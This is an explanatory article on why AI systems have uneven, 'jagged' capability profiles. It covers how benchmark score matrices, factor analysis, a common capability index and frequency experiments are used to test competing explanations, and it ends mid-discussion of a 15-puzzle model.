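# Uneven capability profiles in AI systems and how evaluations detect the gaps

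## What an uneven capability profile is

A capability profile lists an AI system's results by task family or by ability instead of averaging them into one number. The profiles of current systems are uneven, often in ways that people find hard to predict. According to an April 2026 New York Times story reprinted in The Indian Express, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in the summer of 2025. A few months later, when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they advised him to walk.

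Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they usually judge it against what people find easy or hard. It makes performance difficult to predict. We can safely assume that a student who solves an olympiad problem also knows that a car must be at the garage before a mechanic can repair it there, but we can't safely assume the same of a chatbot. A good result on one test therefore leaves some doubt about how the chatbot will do on the next. Researchers disagree about how much doubt is warranted and why the gaps exist.

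### Tasks, benchmarks and scores

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, which teaches it the patterns of that text. They then train it by reinforcement learning. The model works through thousands of problems, and each answer is checked automatically. The check produces a verifiable reward, a signal that strengthens the methods that led to right answers.

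A task family is a group of tasks that call for the same kind of work, such as competition mathematics or reading clocks. Tasks are structurally similar if the same procedure would solve them and they differ only in wording, content or format. For example, adding 27 and 45 as bare figures is structurally similar to adding 27 apples to 45 apples in a story. A geometry proof and a counting problem both belong to competition mathematics, but they are not structurally similar, because a method that solves one is of little use on the other.

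Developers and outside testers measure performance with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items (single questions or tasks) with a scoring rule. An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks or task families that evaluators run and interpret together. The scores of several models on a suite form a table called a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each row is one model's capability profile.

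The columns of a score matrix can be compared by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If x and y are a model's scores on two benchmarks, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A correlation of 1 means the scores on two benchmarks lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a correlation near 0 means they have little or no linear relationship. Because the formula uses only each score's distance from its benchmark's average, subtracting 40 points from every score on one benchmark does not change the correlation. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate perfectly even if every model does well on one and badly on the other.

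To judge a score in human terms, a tester also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items. The choice of group matters because the same score may be far above the baseline for a representative sample of adults but below the baseline for experts. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) name these two groups as the obvious choices in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper. They recommend experts when the concern is, for example, cybersecurity, because the relevant comparison there is with people who write code for a living.

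Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication may make none once the harness includes a calculator. Morris and colleagues distinguish the model layer from the system layer, which includes tools and interfaces. Both people and models use tools in ordinary work, but they note that the usual comparison gives tools to neither.

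### Uneven compared with whom

"Uneven" has two senses, which can differ greatly. Suppose three models and a group of people take a written exam and a clock-reading test, each scored out of 100.

| | Exam | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 70 | 35 |
| Model C | 90 | 50 |
| People | 60 | 90 |

Model C is very uneven compared with people, scoring 30 points above them on the exam and 40 below them on the clocks, but it is not uneven compared with the other models. The three models' exam scores differ from their average of 70 by −20, 0 and +20, and their clock scores differ from their average of 35 by −15, 0 and +15. The products of the paired differences add up to 600. The sums of the squared differences are 800 and 450, and the square root of 800 × 450 is also 600, so the correlation is exactly 1. Someone who knew both scores for models A and B, and C's exam score,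 could have predicted C's clock score exactly.

The human scores do not fit the pattern across the three models. People score 60 on the exam and 90 on the clocks, but the line through the models pairs an exam score of 60 with a clock score of 27.5. A fourth model with exactly the human scores would be perfectly even relative to people and an extreme outlier among the models. Higher scores also need not make a profile more even. Both scores rise from A to C, yet the difference between the model's margin over people on the exam and its margin on the clocks grows from 60 points to 70.

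Most writing on jaggedness has the comparison with people in mind. Morris and colleagues make it part of the definition and call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". They grant that people are uneven too, since nobody is equally good at everything, and for that reason they take groups of people as the baseline. A model with the same peaks and valleys as the group counts as smooth, whatever its level. (They also propose a jaggedness index, which condenses the spread into one number.)

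However, claims about jaggedness are often about whether one skill predicts another, which is a matter of correlation. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's skill at one thing is often a guide to their skill at similar things, but that this does not hold for AI systems. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, drew much the same contrast in 2024 when he described human knowledge and problem-solving as "all highly correlated" (quoted in The Indian Express) and improving together from birth to adulthood.

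The usual examples cannot settle that. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave a good one in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of a year earlier got about half the questions right on GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level questions that can't be answered with a web search, but they struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She guessed that her three-year-old would be able to do that within a year. The models were strikingly uneven compared with people, but finding out whether those that did better on GPQA also did better on the lines requires a score matrix. In the table above, Mitchell's claim would be false for the models because their exam scores perfectly predict their clock scores, and an observer would go wrong only by expecting the human pattern.

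Her claim may still be true on a smaller scale, among structurally similar tasks, where a benchmark total hides the detail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), starts from the experience that a model can answer one prompt correctly and a similar one wrongly after a small change in phrasing, length or format. Gans compares the tasks to a river and the points where the model is reliable to the pylons of a bridge, with the risk of error rising with the distance between pylons. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers a fifth of the distance on short spans and four fifths on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet the weak stretches more often than a count of the stretches would suggest. Doubling the number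 of pylons halves every span but leaves these proportions unchanged, which is how Gans explains why headline scores can rise while surprising failures continue.

The bridge is a theoretical example, not a measurement, and the difference between 5 and 6.8 arises only when a benchmark weights every span equally, regardless of length. A benchmark whose items were distributed like users' own tasks would produce the right average. Even then, a user could not tell from the average which span comes next, which is a fair reason to look at the profile, and at the items within each family, instead of one overall score.

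### Where the idea comes from

As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that AI systems could surpass people at some tasks yet struggle with seemingly basic ones, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception.

The current name, "jagged intelligence", dates from 25 July 2024, according to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy posted that it was his term for the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at very simple ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, replied that he and his co-authors had written about the "jagged frontier" of AI the year before. Twenty minutes after that, Karpathy answered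 that he might have come across the phrase. O'Toole thinks the paper probably did inspire him.

The field experiment Mollick was pointing to remains the best-known evidence that the unevenness matters in real work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. They measured each consultant's performance on a baseline task, then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three conditions: no AI, access to OpenAI's GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Random assignment helps separate the effect of AI from any differences between consultants who would choose to use it and those who wouldn't.

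The researchers had prepared two tasks that both looked like ordinary work to a consultant. In the first, a product-innovation exercise, consultants had to come up with ideas, analyse a market, write and persuade. GPT-4 was good at this, so the exercise lay inside the frontier. The second, a brand-strategy case, required them to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clue that changed the answer.

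Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that on the innovation exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster, and produced output that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

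Consultants did worse on the brand-strategy case when they used GPT-4. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting. Harvard Business School attributes the failure to over-reliance, with consultants trusting a plausible analysis that led them to the wrong conclusion. The group with extra instruction did worst, which fits this explanation and counts against the hope that a brief lesson in prompting will teach people which tasks are beyond the model's abilities.

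These numbers measure how people performed with a model, not the model's own capability profile. A consultant who distrusted GPT-4 on the brand case would not have been hurt by its error, so the drop of 14 to 25 points reflects both the model's weakness and the users' misplaced confidence. The experiment also had only one assignment on each side of the line, one graded for quality and the other marked right or wrong. It gives solid evidence that such a line ran through the consultants' ordinary work and that skilled people failed to see it, but it cannot show how much consulting work lay on either side.

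The paper first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. By then its results for GPT-4 were out of date as a guide to what current models can do. In December 2025, Mollick himself observed in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that very hard mathematics, once a famous example of work outside the frontier, was now inside it, but that models still could not permanently learn new tasks from experience. Training has also changed since GPT-4. Karpathy's review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, identifies reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as that year's major addition to how developers build language models.

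### Three explanations

Weak spots have thus moved from one generation of models to the next, but unevenness has persisted. There are three competing explanations. The general-capability view holds that one underlying ability, a general factor in statistical terms, explains most differences in scores between models, and that departures from it are small. The separate-training view holds that abilities are largely independent and rise together because developers train for all of them. On this view, a model has "a lot of different skills", as the AI researcher François Chollet puts it in a New York Times story reprinted by The Indian Express. Proponents of the measurement view attribute many of the gaps to the comparison with human abilities, the test harness or faulty test items, and only the rest to the models themselves.

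## The case for one general capability behind most scores

The general-capability view takes its main tool from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Even their ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated positively with their marks in classics and mathematics. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, across many cultures and kinds of mental test. Some of the correlations could easily have been negative, because studying French leaves less time for mathematics.

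Spearman proposed that each score has two parts:

x = λg + s

Here x is a person's score on one test, given as a distance above or below the average. The person's general ability, g, is the same for every test. The loading λ (lambda) measures how strongly the test depends on general ability, and it is the same for every person. The specific part s covers everything else, such as practice at that kind of test and luck on the day.

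Suppose we scale x and g so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, and the square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that general ability accounts for. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72, and general ability would account for 81% of the variance in the first and 64% in the second. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them. It yields a number for general ability but doesn't show what that ability consists of or whether it is a single thing.

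### A general factor among language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applies this analysis to models instead of people. The published version uses scores from March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models in the initial sample were close variants of one another, which could have inflated the correlations. The researchers therefore cut the sample to 591, partly by discarding models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

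The 12 tests covered commonsense reasoning, school mathematics, reading comprehension, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations between them were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which is the average of the 12 squared loadings. In people, the mean correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. A set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96.

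Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Models do not tire, so a test can contain thousands of items, and longer tests are more reliable and correlate more strongly with one another. Among the six shortest tests the mean correlation was 0.63, still above the human range. The battery was also narrow. It had no spatial tests, and its three knowledge tests were practically the same test, since they correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

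A single factor alone did not fit the data well, either. The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model produced no interpretable solution. After examining the data, they settled on a model with a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. Oddly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Average scores on both sets were only a little above the 25% that guessing would give, so chance probably hid much of what they had in common.

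Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. When IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its engineers had designed it for *Jeopardy!* questions and that it would probably do badly at reasoning. A test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the person or machine taking it, and a language model's training makes it hard to guarantee that a problem is new to it. If the factor reflects achievement, we could still use it to predict scores on tests like these twelve, but we would have less reason to expect those predictions to hold on tasks unlike anything in training.

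### One scale for models and benchmarks

A complete score matrix like this one is rare. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and testers replace benchmarks that have reached saturation, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may therefore have few benchmarks in common, or none. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

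score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a high slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. This happens when the benchmark's items are all about equally hard.

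Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the model-by-benchmark matrix. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. An old model and a new one can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models link them by having scores on some of each one's benchmarks. To keep those links strong, the researchers dropped models with three or fewer scores. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

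The original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, has a predicted score of about 93%, only 10 points more. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4's predicted score is 3% and GPT-5's is 65%. The same difference in capability produces a 10-point gain on one benchmark and a 62-point gain on the other, so a profile can change very unevenly from one model to the next even if every score depends on a single capability number.

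The public version of the index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark scores per model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

The formula assumes that one number is enough, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true. Its success at prediction is better evidence for one general capability than the fact that it can be fitted to the data. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average, and the root-mean-square error over the whole dataset is about 10 points. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second component that fits this pattern.

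The index's capability estimates also predict a measure from outside the index. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data for a comparison. The estimates are built from trivia, mathematics and video questions, yet they predict the time horizon better than most individual benchmarks do. The time-horizon tasks are mostly software work, so this result adds only one more family of tasks to the evidence.

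### Two numbers per model

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) use data to determine how many numbers are needed. The two Microsoft researchers gathered published scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, then merged variants of the same model or benchmark because near-duplicates would have made prediction trivial. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs.

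The question they asked concerns the rank of this matrix, which is the number of separate patterns needed to build it. In a rank-1 matrix, every entry is a number for the row times a number for the column, like general ability times loading in Spearman's model. A rank-2 matrix adds a second such product:

x = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Each further rank allows a closer match to the known scores. It also leaves more room to fit accidents, such as a lucky run or an unusual harness, which are no help in predicting other scores. The researchers therefore hid some of the known scores, filled in the matrix at different ranks and compared the results with what they had hidden. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks. When they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each from older ones and some of its own scores, rank 2 again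 did best on the transformed scale they went on to use, although on raw scores the first three ranks did about equally well.

The first of the two patterns looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction and with similar strength, and it ranks the leading models at the top and small or old ones at the bottom. The pattern is strong partly because the models compared differ so much in age. The second pattern does not follow overall capability, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much newer GPT-5.5 on it. Coding and long-document benchmarks load on this pattern in the opposite direction from web research and competition mathematics benchmarks.

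Zeng and Papailiopoulos also examined blocks of the matrix with no missing scores, where they could directly calculate how much variance each pattern explains.

| Benchmarks in block | Models in block | First pattern | First two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are impressive, but the blocks are small. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so it is less surprising that two of the five cover most of the variation. The hidden-score test draws on the whole matrix and is the stronger evidence. (The 85% that the two researchers quote for Ilić and Gignac's general factor should not be set beside these figures, since the published paper gives 65.6%.)

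Their prediction tool, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the two ends of the scale, where a single point matters more. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. BenchPress then puts all benchmarks on a common scale and estimates each missing score as the sum of an overall average, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a rank-2 correction. It converts the result back to a percentage. Strictly, this method describes each model by three numbers, its offset and the two in the correction.

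When half of a model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of about 4.6 points, though some errors were much larger. The median error is close to the noise in the scores themselves, since repeating a test can move a score by 1 to 3 points and using a different harness can move it by more than 5. BenchPress also ranked pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points.

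A few benchmarks provide most of the information. BenchPress predicted the rest of the public scores with a median error of 3.93 points from the best five, which were GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of the doctoral-level GPQA), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), the Codeforces rating (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). A cheaper set, which keeps GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and adds two mathematics tests and a coding test, had a median error of 4.55 points.

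Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they were, because the researchers chose the five using the same matrix and counted the revealed scores as errors of zero. In a stricter trial, they predicted scores for 27 models, using only models released before each one. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it seems, because with ten scores revealed, a good part of each model's record counted as perfectly predicted.

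BenchPress's error is about forty times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. It does worse on weaker models, models without reasoning training, and models that have few known scores or no close match in the matrix. It also does worse on new models when all its data come from much older ones. It predicts benchmark scores least accurately when they vary widely between models, when few models have taken the benchmark, or when no other benchmark correlates strongly with it. Removing all the other benchmarks in a category, such as mathematics, did not noticeably worsen predictions for the one that remained, as we would expect if most of the useful information is general.

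Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a benchmark can still be worth running even when scores on other benchmarks predict its result. It can show where a model fails, whether the questions were in its training data and how well it handles new kinds of data. Published results also influence what developers try to improve.

### Why there might be a common cause

Language models have more in common with one another than people do. Developers pretrain them on overlapping text with the same objective, next-word prediction. The text includes proofs, recipes, court rulings and gossip, so a model that gets better at predicting all of it is likely to gain on many benchmarks at once. Ilić and Gignac point out that training also processes all text the same way, whatever its subject.

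Scale would then explain much of why some models have more general capability than others. In Ilić and Gignac's sample the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and the steepest gains came below about 10 billion. Better evidence comes from families of models that share algorithms and training data and differ mainly in scale. Ho and colleagues had enough data on three such families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. They modelled capability as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

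C = k log F + b

F is the compute, k is the gain from more of it, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168. The logarithm is natural, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × 2.30, or about 0.39 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate is rough, with k ranging from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families, but it makes a common cause more credible than correlations alone can. The inference is weaker across different developers, because a company that can afford more compute can also afford more specialised training in every field, which would also raise all the scores together.

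### What to expect from a new and unusual benchmark

If one general capability is behind most scores, a new benchmark should rank models in roughly the order of that capability, even when its tasks are unlike earlier ones. The first few results should also predict the others. Suppose GPT-4, with a capability score of 1.60, gets 10% on the new benchmark and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets 60%. Solving Epoch's formula for these two results gives a slope of about 2.48 and a difficulty of about 2.49. OpenAI's o1, at 2.28, should then get about 37%. A result of 33% or 42% would be an ordinary prediction error. If o1 got 5%, or if many weaker models beat stronger ones, the benchmark would be measuring something that general capability doesn't account for.

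The view can't be used to estimate how hard the benchmark will be until a model has been tested on it. It also doesn't imply that tasks easy for people will be easy for models, as the earlier clock-reading example showed.

The evidence for this view is also weakest for unusual benchmarks. BenchPress was less accurate without a benchmark's closest neighbours, and a truly unusual test has no close neighbours. Its matrix included only benchmarks with published scores from at least eight models, which favours the kinds of test that developers already care about. Audio, robotics and scientific simulation remain untried.

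## The case that abilities are trained one by one

Benchmark scores could also rise together because developers work on everything at once. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham asks whether the one dimension that dominates the scores is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. If it is contingent, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one, which they do because customers want models that can handle many kinds of task.

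The score matrix would look much the same whether training one ability improved the others or each had to be trained separately. Suppose that a month of coding practice adds 10 points to a model's coding score and nothing to its mathematics score, and that mathematics practice works the same way. A developer trains its first model for one month on each subject, its second for two and its third for three. Both scores rise by 10 points from each model to the next, so the correlation between them is exactly 1, even though practice in one subject never improved the other.

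Some AI systems have learned a single ability, while others have learned many from the same training. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks after training only to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text.

### The component that picks out Claude

To look for evidence that abilities are trained one by one, Burnham examined the variation in benchmark scores that general capability does not explain. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. His data were the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at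 least eight scores.

The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, as we would expect of general capability. Burnham compared the others with components from random data of the same shape. The second was of borderline significance, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
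|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

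A model ranks high on this component if, for its general level, it is good at long jobs with software and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Burnham's explanation is that Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through many programming steps on its own, and that this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, as it should have in a purely deep world.

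Burnham calls this only a little evidence for the contingent world, and his method may have exaggerated the family resemblance. He filled in each missing score from its five nearest neighbours in the data, so some of the filled-in Claude scores may come mainly from other Claude models. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar second pattern in a different matrix.

Burnham gives more weight to how developers spend their money. They are investing heavily in specialised training data, including simulated work environments for particular industries, which would be odd if progress in one field automatically brought progress in another. But he points out that training on this data could still carry over well to other fields.

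### Common tasks and rare tasks

If abilities develop separately, a model's skill at each task should depend on how much it has practiced that task. Pretraining on internet text provides much more practice at some tasks than at others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this difference in practice matters even for tasks that one simple procedure would solve.

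The main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all, but people use some far more than others. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forum members use 13 to hide spoilers. These were also the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text.

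McCoy and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 which shift they had used, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. The match between accuracy and frequency isn't perfect, since 13 was by far the most common shift in C4 but not the easiest for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from C4.

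A sorting experiment helps rule out the explanation that models score lower on rare versions of a task only because those versions are harder. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which appears about 150 times less often in C4. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which appear about equally often in web text, so reversing an order was not much harder in itself.

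The answer's own probability mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones, which the researchers had made by replacing some words in the ordinary sentences and shuffling the result. Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, suggests why:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely that answer is in ordinary writing. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit, so the second factor would make no difference. If its knowledge is imperfect, it can choose a likely sentence over the correct one. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own". Suppose "owl" fits the cipher text 9 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000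 times as likely in ordinary writing. Overall, "own" is then about 111 times as likely as "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

They also never claimed that GPT-4 was incapable of these tasks. They deliberately used basic prompts and wanted to know which of two tasks was harder.

### What reasoning training changed

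A year later the same researchers repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that most of the difference between common and rare versions of a task disappeared. GPT-4 had formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1 formed 100% and 99.9% correctly.

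Scores near 100% could have hidden a remaining weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 again did better at alphabetical than at reverse order. On improbable sentences, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although its accuracy was the same. The answer's probability still had a clear effect, with accuracy on the cipher falling from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

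Newer tests show that frequency still matters in some cases. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a method for writing better prompts, found that its prompts helped most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The result suggests that the models could partly do the rare versions but needed the procedure spelled out, though some of the models, including GPT-4o, were already old.

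*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and varies how rare the words are. On one kind of passive sentence, seven models with only pretraining chose the correct version in 80.4% of pairs with common words and 65.8% with the rarest. On a construction with "there" as a dummy subject, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% with common words to 88.6% with the rarest. But when six of the models had to give yes-or-no judgements on that same construction, accuracy fell from 88.5% with common words to 76.1% with the rarest. The effect of rarity therefore depends on both the grammar tested and the question format.

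*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in five languages that hobbyists use as curiosities. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the best result in the rare languages was 11.2%, even with documentation in the prompt and several chances to correct errors.

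| Language | Public code repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Lack of practice is probably part of the reason, but the inventors of these languages also made them hard on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Scores also don't closely follow how common each of the five languages is. Befunge-98 has less than a twentieth as many repositories as Brainfuck, but its best score is nearly twice as high.

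### Setting the frequency by experiment

Separating frequency from difficulty requires controlling the training text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by mixing newly invented tasks into the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, choosing how often each task appeared and how complex it was. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

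The researchers explain this with a simplified model that learns many tasks at once but has room for only a limited number of features, the internal patterns it uses to make predictions. Each feature has a utility:

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces error on that task

Training keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how much a feature reduces error on a task multiplied by the task's share of the examples. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and a rare one 10%, and each has three useful features that reduce its error by 10, 5 and 2. The utilities are 9, 4.5 and 1.8 for the common task and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for the rare one. A model with room for three features learns only those for the common task, however long it trains. It needs room for a fourth to begin learning the rare task.

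Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many training steps and then brought it back. Small models learned a little of the task, then forgot it as training on the common tasks resumed. Larger models had already learned the common tasks well enough that further training on them changed little, so they kept what they had learned of the rare task and built on it.

The simplified model could explain why bigger AI models do better on almost everything even if abilities are trained separately. No two tasks in the simplified model share a feature, so learning one can never help with another. Extra size still improves performance on task after task, and a statistician looking only at the scores might well find a general factor. The simplified model therefore shows that separate abilities could produce a general factor. It doesn't show how separate abilities are in practice, because real tasks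 presumably do share features.

### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

A gap can form even within a single task. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid. He wrote each puzzle as a sentence. Each sentence began with 16 tokens for the starting board, then listed the number of each tile moved, and ended with a full stop once the puzzle was solved. An ordinary solving program produced a million such sentences from random starting boards, and the model learned to predict the next token.

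On 3,000 new random boards, the model matched the program's solution move for move 2,996 times. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed two. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the model's training included only a million starting positions.

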